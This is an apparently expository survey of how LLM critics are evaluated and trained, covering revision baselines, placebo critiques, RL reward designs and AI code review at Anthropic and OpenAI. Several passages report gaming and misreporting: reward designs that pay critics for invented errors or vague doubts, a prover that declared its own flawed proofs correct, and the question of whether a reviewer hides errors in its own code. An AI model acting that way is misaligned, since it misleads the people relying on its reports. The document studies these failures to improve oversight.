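A strong reviser may ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch, in which case even "try again" could look like good feedback. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) measures how much this matters when one model reviews another's draft. The study varied the draft and had no separate critic, but the same problem affects experiments with critiques.

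In one of their set-ups, GPT-4o-mini wrote drafts and the stronger Gemini Flash reviewed them. They also tested Gemini on the question alone, and with an "empty" draft that had the right format but no real content. The percentages of right answers were:

| Condition | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's draft, unrevised | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemini reviews the draft | 87.4 | 78.1 |
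| Gemini sees only the question | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemini reviews an empty draft | 90.4 | 86.0 |

On the science questions, Gemini did slightly better without the draft than with it, so the 54-point difference between the first two rows does not show that reviewing the draft helped. On programming, reviewing did help, but an empty draft helped more than a real one. Ning and colleagues suggest that Gemini got stuck with poor choices in the weaker model's code.

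When the roles were swapped, the draft itself became useful. On its own, GPT-4o-mini got 34.3% of the science questions right, compared with 57.6% when reviewing Gemini's drafts. An experiment on critiques is therefore easiest to interpret if it also reports how well the reviser does when given only the question.

### Fresh attempts with the same budget

Even a reviser no stronger than the original writer can improve an answer just by having a second attempt, so a fair test gives the writer the same number of fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4 on programming problems. Writing ten programs and repairing each failure once had 1.05 times the success rate of writing 20 fresh programs. Writing two programs and attempting ten repairs of each had 0.97 times the success rate of writing 22 fresh ones.

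Each revised answer in Jin and colleagues' experiments takes two runs of the larger model, so it can similarly be compared with two fresh answers. On GPQA, eight revised answers scored higher than 16 fresh ones (86.4% to 83.8%), but four revised answers scored lower than eight fresh ones (77.3% to 81.3%). On competition mathematics, with a different pair of models, eight revised answers scored 85.0% and 16 fresh ones 86.7%. IFEval was the only benchmark where revision did better at every number of runs, and it did so even with the worst critiques.

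In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati varied the detail of the feedback but kept it always true. GPT-4 worked on puzzles that ordinary software can check, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The software could report that the colouring was wrong, name the first clash or list every clash. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), an earlier study of the colouring task, found insignificant differences between these kinds of feedback.

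Stechly and colleagues kept most of the gains even when they gave GPT-4 no feedback and just repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer. The checker helped mainly by identifying a right answer when one appeared, so success after several rounds of detailed feedback isn't evidence that the detail helped. GPT-4 is an old model, and its inability to use a list of clashes doesn't show that newer models would also ignore one.

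### Placebo critiques

Researchers can test whether the content of a critique matters by replacing it with one that looks similar but doesn't apply. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) did this for lie detection by shuffling GPT-4's feedback between examples. Performance fell significantly, so the feedback must have contained useful information about particular examples. The random critiques in Jin and colleagues' experiment are a less strict control, because they come from answers to the same question and may still contain relevant hints.

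Placebos can also match the form of real feedback more closely. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gives models feedback on which software tests caught which faults. Its placebo uses the same template and number of detected faults, but randomly reassigns the tests and faults. The experiment uses the same number of model calls for both kinds of feedback.

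The most direct comparison of specific and generic feedback comes from İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. He gave three very small code models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, further attempts at problems on which eight earlier attempts had failed. There were 290 such cases. Every condition had the same number of new attempts, and a solution had to pass hidden tests as well as visible ones:

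| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

(İşcan reports the differences between conditions, and the first two counts are calculated from those.) The facts came from failed tests, so they resemble the counterexample in a good objection. Models given these facts solved more than twice as many cases as models given generic bullet points in the same format. But they did no better than when they started again without seeing the failed program. Seeing it seems to have held them back, and the facts only made up for this.

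The result might not hold for larger models, which can make better use of feedback. It isn't fully settled for small models either, since the advantage of facts over generic points reversed in a small separate sample. Still, few studies have included such a test. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) reports that earlier research on self-repair lacked a placebo to separate the content of feedback from its form.

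### Answers that were already right

Olausson and colleagues and İşcan tried repairs only on programs that had failed their tests. Without tests, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and a reviser can change a right answer to a wrong one. Tyen and colleagues therefore reported separate results for solutions that had reached the right answer despite a faulty step. In one such solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting a list but included it in the final answer.

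On the puzzles about shuffled objects, restarting at the mistake fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, restarting would raise an original accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is an original accuracy of about 87%, though this is a rough estimate because the 6.7% represents only three of 45 right answers.

In Ning and colleagues' data, a net gain hides such losses. When GPT-5-mini reviewed a weaker model's answers to 451 very difficult questions, it corrected 71 wrong answers but spoiled 37 of the 57 right ones. Many of those 57 may have been lucky guesses, since the weaker model was right only 12.6% of the time. A more accurate model would start with more right answers that a review could spoil.

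Vague doubts are a particular problem because they apply equally well to right and wrong answers. A system that revises whenever a critic raises one will keep revising right answers. The same problem can arise when developers train critics on whether their critiques lead to successful revisions. If the training includes only wrong answers, the critic is never penalized for objecting to a right one.

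## Training critics with rewards for checkable criticism

Developers usually train critics with reinforcement learning, so the reward determines whether a critic scores highest by naming an error, inventing one, voicing a vague doubt or saying nothing. In the payoff model, even a small reward for vague doubt changed the critic's best choice, and several real training systems unintentionally reward vagueness.

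### Planted bugs as an answer key

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from programs in which contractors had planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues had the contractors describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the edited program to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

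The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the program, three written by models and one that came from the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

A contractor who knows about the planted bug can easily see whether a critique names it. A critique that reports no problem or only a vague doubt should rank low because it misses the bug. Invented errors are harder to penalize, because knowing about the planted bug doesn't help a contractor check an obscure complaint about another line. Planted bugs therefore test the critic's recall much better than its precision.

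Training on code with planted bugs made a large difference. Critics trained only on unedited code did so badly in automated tests that the researchers didn't have people evaluate them. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed with each other less often without a known bug to refer to, and that this made the reward model worse. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs.

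### A bonus for each quoted passage

Training also made CriticGPT cautious. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, its critiques were much more precise than ordinary ChatGPT's but sometimes less complete. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search at the time of use. They forced the critic to start a comment by quoting some of the code, sampled four ways of continuing, kept the two that the reward model liked best, and forced another quotation. After four rounds they had 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

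reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another quotes five passages and has a score of 0.6. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the first critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the second ranks higher, with 1.6 against 1.4. By changing the bonus, the researchers produced versions that quoted between two and five passages on average. The versions that quoted more were more complete, but they also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks.

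The forced quotations give every comment a location and ensure that the critic always comments. But each quotation earns the same bonus whatever the critic writes after it. With a bonus of 0.2, adding a vague or false comment raises the total score whenever it lowers the reward-model score by less than 0.2. The format is also less suited to bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to localize. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be like this, but they didn't investigate such cases.

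Other attempts to reward completeness have had similar trouble. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained by comparing its critiques with human ones. When the reward was recall, the model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The team switched to a reward based on F1, which also accounts for precision. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critiques, so the team added an instruction to check for repeated arguments before the comparison.

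### Checking the critic's reasons

An error in a proof may be an argument that fails rather than a line that someone has altered. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

The first version of the reward multiplied a format factor by a score accuracy factor. The format factor was 1 if the critic's response had the required layout and 0 otherwise. Score accuracy was 1 minus the difference between the critic's score and an expert's. A critic could thus get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the fault.

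Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the critic's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating became a third factor:

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the reported faults

The flawed proof about the circle shows what this changes. Its fatal error is in step 9, which assumes that a shortest curve exists, so suppose an expert gives it 0. A critic also gives it 0, but on the grounds that step 0 uses the wrong formula for the length of a curve. The formula is in fact correct. Without the third factor, this critique earns 1 × 1 = 1. With it, the critique earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Applying the meta-verifier's rubric to some other responses in the right format gives these rewards:

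| Faults reported | Critic's score | Score accuracy | Quality of faults | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9 assumes that a shortest curve exists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 0 uses the wrong formula | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows follow from how the rubric treats an analysis that reports no faults. Such an analysis counts as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong, so only the score factor penalizes a missed error. But if the critic reports no faults and still gives the proof 0, the score doesn't match the analysis, so the quality rating drops to 0.5.

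A vague doubt is harder to score. If the critic writes "The argument isn't rigorous enough" and gives the proof 0, the meta-verifier has to decide whether this fault exists and whether the critic analysed it accurately. The proof does lack rigour, so a lenient meta-verifier could rate the remark 1, while a strict one could rate it 0 for not saying where or why.

With the third factor, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and its scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and training had rewarded the critic for high ratings from the meta-verifier. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic reporting faults that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. The critic could also have raised its average by reporting fewer faults, but that would probably have made its scores less accurate.

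The team also used the critic's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs, which provides some less circular evidence. According to expert graders, the resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a lot of computation per problem in both cases. The critic was evidently good enough to train a strong prover, but these results don't show how much the third factor contributed.

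Shao and colleagues also rewarded the prover for criticizing its own work. Before this, a prover asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The new reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24. A prover that writes a wrong proof earns 0.24 if it correctly identifies the fatal error and nothing if it declares the proof correct.

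Other developers have since applied the idea outside mathematics. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), on models that check images, requires a reason only for a negative verdict and compares two kinds of reason that can be checked, written explanations and boxes drawn on the image. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether a source supports a claim. In one example, a version trained only on verdicts returned "Not Attributable" with no explanation, while the version rewarded for its reasoning pointed out that the word "significantly" was missing from the source and suggested a fix.

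### How much the reward for reasons contributes

To measure the effect of rewarding reasons separately, Kong and colleagues trained the same open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, with two different rewards. One paid only for the right verdict. The other used the four-level scale from VerifierBench, which also grades the reasons. They then made three further changes, each on top of the previous ones, and tested every version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

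| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More proofs labelled by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight checks of each proof | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the model for its reasons raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, without making it reject more valid ones. If about half of the 94 proofs were invalid, the gain is only two or three proofs. The test also scored only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved. The reward still gave half credit for rejecting an invalid proof with a vague or invented reason. A reward that gave no credit in those cases might have had a different effect.

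Adding more expert labels made the critic reject too often, because the researchers had chosen difficult proofs for labelling and most of these contained errors. To balance the training data, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had accepted. The critic then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, up from 56.8%. This change was much larger than the one from rewarding reasons, which suggests that a critic needs plenty of sound work in its training as well as a good reward.

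They also ran the critic eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. This lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only 2 percentage points. The drop would have been much larger if false objections came up at random, so the critic must object to mostly the same valid proofs each time. A majority vote would therefore remove few of these false objections.

### Paying for successful repairs

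A simpler approach is to reward the critic when its critique leads to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code with a method called CTRL. A second model revises a program using the critique, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training requires tests for every problem, but the finished critic can work without them.

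Training compares several critiques of the same program. Suppose one critique names the real bug, a second invents a bug, and a third says "try a different approach". All three lead to programs that pass, while a fourth critique leads to one that fails. The average reward is 0.75, so the first three each score 0.25 above average, and the critic becomes more likely to write all of them. Over many programs, naming the real bug should succeed more often than the alternatives, but this advantage shows up in the reward only on programs that the reviser wouldn't have fixed anyway.

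The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder as critic and reviser. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the results as a percentage of all problems were:

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Trained only to imitate good critiques | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

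CTRL's gains came as much from breaking fewer correct programs as from fixing more incorrect ones. The critic trained by imitation broke more than a third of the programs that were already correct, while CTRL broke about a ninth. CTRL's critic also helped a stronger model. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the critic raised the share solved from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic, compared with 35.4% with the untrained one.

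As in the repair experiments, a critic can get credit for describing its own solution instead of the error. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that CTRL's critiques led to rewriting. Programs revised using these critiques were less similar to the originals than those revised using self-critique (0.31 against 0.48 on their measure). On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the originals. Fixing a bad program may require a larger rewrite, so these figures don't show whether the critic was diagnosing errors or working around them.

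### Why successful repairs don't teach judgement

A critic trained on repairs may still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three repair rewards on grade-school mathematics problems. One paid for a right answer after revision, another for the gain in correctness, and the third mainly for correcting wrong answers:

| What happens to the answer | Revised answer | Gain | Correction |
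|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it rarely spoiled right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but also risked spoiling right ones.

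An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of the answers are wrong, and an objection leads the reviser to fix 20% of the wrong answers and spoil 20% of the right ones. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can object to everything or to nothing. If the reward is for the revised answer, objecting to everything gains 6.7 points per hundred answers from repairs but loses 13.3 from spoiled answers, so objecting to nothing is better. The reward for gain gives the same result, because it only subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change. If the reward is for correction, a spoiled answer loses only 0.2 points. Objecting to everything then gains 6.7 points and loses 2.7, so it is better than objecting to nothing.

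Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. In the first, it earned 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer was right. In the second, it earned 1 for a right answer after revision plus 0.2 for a right verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage had produced. On the MATH problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B, they got these results:

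| Training | Right verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Both stages, but no reward for verdicts or penalty for drift in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% |

The critic's verdicts improved much more than the revised answers did. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers skipped the first stage, so much of it seems to come from the small reward for verdicts in the second stage. Neither stage checks the critic's reasons. If a critic rejects a wrong answer because of an invented error and the reviser happens to correct the answer, the critic still receives the full reward of 1.2.

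*ProCrit* (2026), on detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, deals with generic criticism more directly. It gives no reward for feedback that doesn't visibly improve the answer, so that the critic won't learn to make generic remarks. This discourages useless remarks, but a generic remark that happens to come before an improvement can still earn a reward.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the model that receives the criticism. The model answered science questions, then received stock messages that opposed its answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after these messages rose from 38% to 51%. Such training might also improve repair rewards for critics. If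 a reviser changes its answer whenever it is questioned, "are you sure?" will fix some wrong answers, and the critic will be rewarded each time. Critics would be rewarded less often for such remarks if the reviser changed its answer only when given a reason.

### Letting an outside test decide

*RLAC* (2025) describes a method that tests the objection itself, which the repair rewards never do. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, and an external validator checks it. For a biography, this is a factual claim that the validator looks up in Wikipedia, and for a program, it is a test case. If the validator confirms the failure, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

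An objection that the validator can't use counts as a failure, so "some of the dates may be wrong" earns the critic as little as an invented error. The critic must always raise an objection, so it always fails on a flawless answer. This does little harm because the validator rejects the objection. The critic also learns nothing from an answer on which every objection fails, because it learns by comparing confirmed and rejected objections to the same answer.

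Checking one suspicious claim instead of every claim greatly reduces the number of checks needed in training. On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the method got 88.9% of the facts right after about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact needed 439,000 and reached 86.7%. In programming, the method scored slightly higher than one that ran all the available tests (56.6 against 55.9), while running 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

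This training depends on the validator's accuracy. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, a smaller writer got 60.7% of its facts right after training, slightly below the 61.9% before. A validator can also make consistent mistakes. It could count true facts missing from Wikipedia as errors, and the critic would then learn to look for such facts. In programming experiments, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that high recall, meaning the verifier accepts most correct answers, wasn't enough to ensure useful training rewards, although each verifier had only one training run.

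The critic also has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, the smaller writer got 82.5% of its facts right, about the same as the 81.7% it got with a critic that kept training. But it did so by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In programming, the writer learned to avoid the errors that the frozen critic looked for, so the share of that critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

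This reward can encourage nitpicking. Any confirmed error earns 1, so the critic gains as much from reporting a wrong middle name as from reporting a wrong cause of death. If minor errors are easier to find, the critic will probably learn to report those. Weighting confirmed errors by severity would help, but someone would then have to judge how severe each error is.

### Training without a validator

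Most work people need help checking comes with no tests, answer key or encyclopedia. Planted errors or authors' replies can substitute for these, and GoodPoint uses authors' replies.

Shao and colleagues used more model calls to label new proofs. For each proof, the critic wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked the faults they reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score as its label. If no reported fault held up, the label was 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and in spot checks, its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

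The procedure can't label an error that all of the analyses miss. A proof with such an error gets a 1, so if a later critic finds the error and gives the proof a 0, the critic's score accuracy is 0 and it gets no reward. Training would then discourage the critic from improving on its predecessors by finding errors they missed. More analyses per proof make this rarer, but they don't help with a kind of error that the model never detects.

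Researchers can also test whether a critic has flagged the right step, using a method similar to Math-Shepherd's for labeling steps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a test on 800 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A model tried to finish each solution four times from just before the step that the critic had flagged and four times from just after it. It succeeded less often when it started after the flagged step, as one would expect if that step contained the error. Like Math-Shepherd's labels, the test requires a known final answer and can't distinguish a false step from an unhelpful one.

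### Room for justified doubt

If only confirmed objections earn anything, a critic has no reason to mention an error that it can't locate. Take the earlier example of a critic that is 90% sure an answer is wrong but has only a 10% chance of naming the right reason. Suppose that the answer is a proof, and that it is either fatally flawed or completely correct. The critic can give its best guess at the reason, reject the proof without naming a fault, or accept it. Its average rewards would be:

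| Reward | Best guess at the reason | Rejection without a fault | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score accuracy only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, all factors | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| VerifierBench scale | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Confirmed objections only, as in RLAC | 0.10 | 0 | – |

The VerifierBench row assumes that a right guess earns full marks and that the grader treats a bare rejection like a vague one. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric, the critic does best by giving a low score and admitting that it found no fault. The rule that lowers the rating when the score and analysis don't match happens to protect honest doubt. The VerifierBench scale slightly favours guessing, because it penalises a wrong reason no more than a missing one. RLAC's rule forces the critic to guess, and 90% of its guesses earn nothing.

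Even when a critic is rewarded for expressing doubt, it may not be rewarded for saying how strong that doubt is. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one factor in the reward is score accuracy, which falls in proportion to the error in the critic's score. If a critic sees a 70% chance that a proof has a fatal flaw and a 30% chance that it is perfect, it averages 0.7 on this factor by scoring the proof 0, but only 0.5 by scoring it 0.5, so it does best to sound certain. ProCrit's reward for the critic's score is also linear and has the same effect. A Brier score would reward the critic for stating the 70% chance of a flaw.

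Some recent systems are stricter about unresolved cases. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can look for more evidence before deciding whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. If it reaches its limit without a verdict, it gets the lowest reward. This discourages endless checking, but "I can't tell" never earns a higher reward than a guess. *VeriLogic* (2026), on logical reasoning, allows the verdict "Unknown", which needs no proof and earns a reward if it matches the correct label. This rewards a model for recognizing that a question is open, which is different from admitting that it can't work out the answer.

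A training system could avoid the conflict by rewarding two outputs separately. The critic would earn one reward for each specific objection that survives a check, and another, set by a proper scoring rule, for its stated probability that the answer is wrong. A vague remark would not increase either reward. Developers could calculate the second reward using problems with planted errors or answer keys.

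### What each reward pays for

These are the rewards for criticism of a flawed answer. Silence means the critic accepts the answer. An objection counts as true and specific here if it names the decisive error.

| Reward | True specific objection | Invented error | Vague doubt | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT, human rankings | High if it names the planted bug | Low if the rater sees that it is false | Low, because it misses the bug | Low, because it misses the bug |
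| CriticGPT, search | Reward-model score plus bonus | Reward-model score plus bonus | Reward-model score plus bonus | Impossible |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, without meta-verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, with meta-verification | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on the meta-verifier | 0 |
| VerifierBench scale | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CTRL | 1 if the revision passes | 1 if the revision passes | 1 if the revision passes | 1 if the revision passes anyway |
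| Critique-RL, first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critique-RL, second stage | 0.2, plus 1 if the revision is right | 0.2, plus 1 if the revision is right | 0.2, plus 1 if the revision is right | 1 if the revision is right anyway |
| RLAC | 1 | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

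## Critics in use in code review, paper checking and audits

Organisations that use critics every day rarely have an answer key for training or grading them. Instead, they count what happens after the criticism, such as how often programmers change their code or a team has to undo a change. These counts cover far more work than any experiment, but they usually lack a control group and often come from a company that sells the critic.

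Critics are especially common in code review. According to figures collected in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), GitHub's Copilot had done more than 60 million reviews by June 2026, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involved an agent.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes the path of a typical change:

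1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel.
3. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the survivors by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the change.
5. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
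6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo whatever breaks.

The vote is similar to meta-verification, but it is applied to finished comments instead of during training. A vague comment such as "The error handling could be more robust" gives the voting agents nothing to confirm, so they should reject it if they require evidence. The team does seem to value evidence, as *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that it gives its agents tests that let them back up their work.

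Anthropic also sells a reviewer that works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, it posts its findings on the lines where it found the problems but doesn't approve or block changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's own changes that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* (2026) adds that the reviewer finds problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 per change, and that people mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

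That last figure depends on people marking findings. A programmer who thinks a comment is wrong can ignore it without marking it, so the true share of wrong comments may be much higher.

A reviewer that always finds something can also stop a change from ever being finished. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Comments on old code may be true, but they don't help decide whether to accept the new code.

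### When a comment is worth posting

OpenAI's reviewer is part of Codex, its programming agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Unlike the payoff model for critics, this formula includes the reader's time. Here are four comments with invented numbers. The costs are in minutes, and a false alarm costs 20 minutes on top of the time spent checking it:

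| Comment | Chance it is correct | Time saved if correct | Time to check | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a probable bug | 80% | 60 | 10 | 34 |
| Names an improbable bug | 30% | 60 | 10 | −6 |
| Points out a typo in a private notebook | 100% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "The error handling may need another look" | 50% | 60 | 60 | −40 |

The vague comment has the lowest value, even with a 50% chance of a real bug, because the reader has to search for the bug. The comment about the typo has a negative value even though it is certainly correct.

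Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. They make the opposite choice when training models to write code, where an automatic checker should catch as many mistakes as possible and its false alarms don't take up a programmer's time. They warn against using one critic for both jobs, partly because a model trained to pass an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code.

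The Codex reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks. People judged comments from several versions of the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the change itself, but it also raised many false alarms. Codex, with special training for review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. This comparison is better evidence than usage figures because people assessed the comments directly.

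### What acceptance rates leave out

By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This figure is often called an acceptance rate, and it is easy to mistake for precision, the share of comments that are correct.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments and authors act on 53. Perhaps 40 of those identify real bugs, and the authors make the other 13 changes only because that is quicker than arguing. If 20 of the 47 ignored comments also identify real bugs, which nobody has time to fix, the reviewer's precision is 60%. If all the ignored comments are false, it is 40%. Neither figure shows how many bugs the reviewer missed.

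How a team works can also shift the rate. Trębacz and colleagues mention that Codex often helps authors make the change, so acting on a doubtful comment takes less effort. If open findings block a change, as they do on the Claude Code team, authors have another reason to comply. Over 80% of reactions to Codex's comments are positive, but this share has the further problem that it counts only people who choose to react.

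Codex comments on 36% of the changes that it wrote entirely. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two rates as roughly similar and take this as a sign that the model isn't hiding errors from its own reviews. But if it missed its own subtle errors and commented only on obvious ones, the share of comments that lead to changes could stay just as high.

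Trębacz and colleagues also ran a controlled test of their AI reviewer's recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The AI reviewer found a large share of the serious problems, even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. With less reasoning time, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test left out any problem that both the earlier reviewer and the people had overlooked, so it can't show how much the AI reviewer misses in total. The researchers warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

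### What revert rates leave out

A revert undoes a change that has already been merged, so it can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. Wang reports that the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

The number of reverts may still have risen. If the team reverted 20 of 1,000 changes in June, and the number of changes then doubled while the share reverted fell by 40%, it would have reverted 24 of 2,000 in September. Programmers can also fix a fault with another change, or switch off the new feature, instead of reverting the original change. Bugs that nobody has noticed don't lead to reverts either.

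The figures also don't isolate the effect of the critics. Tests, human approval and gradual release catch errors too, and the model that writes the code may have improved over the summer. Making changes smaller would also lower the share that gets reverted, since less could go wrong in each one.

Other teams have seen the opposite trend. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per change rose by 243% as teams went from low to high use of AI. The number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%. Osmani points out that Faros sells tools in this market, and its data describes AI use in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI review either. But it shows that Anthropic's falling revert rate isn't an automatic result of using more AI.

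### A second model's opinion

Every reviewer that Anthropic describes is Claude, and a vote among copies of one model won't catch an error that they all overlook. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) looked for such errors in five weeks of his own logs. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these, the other model reported at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 at least one of the confirmed bugs was serious. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files.

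About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them. In Anthropic's data, people marked only 1% as incorrect. The difference is probably due largely to how the errors were counted, since here Claude gave a verdict on every finding.

The numbers are rough, as paddo says. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. He also had Claude review at medium effort, and it might have found some of the bugs at a higher setting. Showing that a different model helps more than a second opinion from the same one would require giving Claude an equal number of extra attempts.

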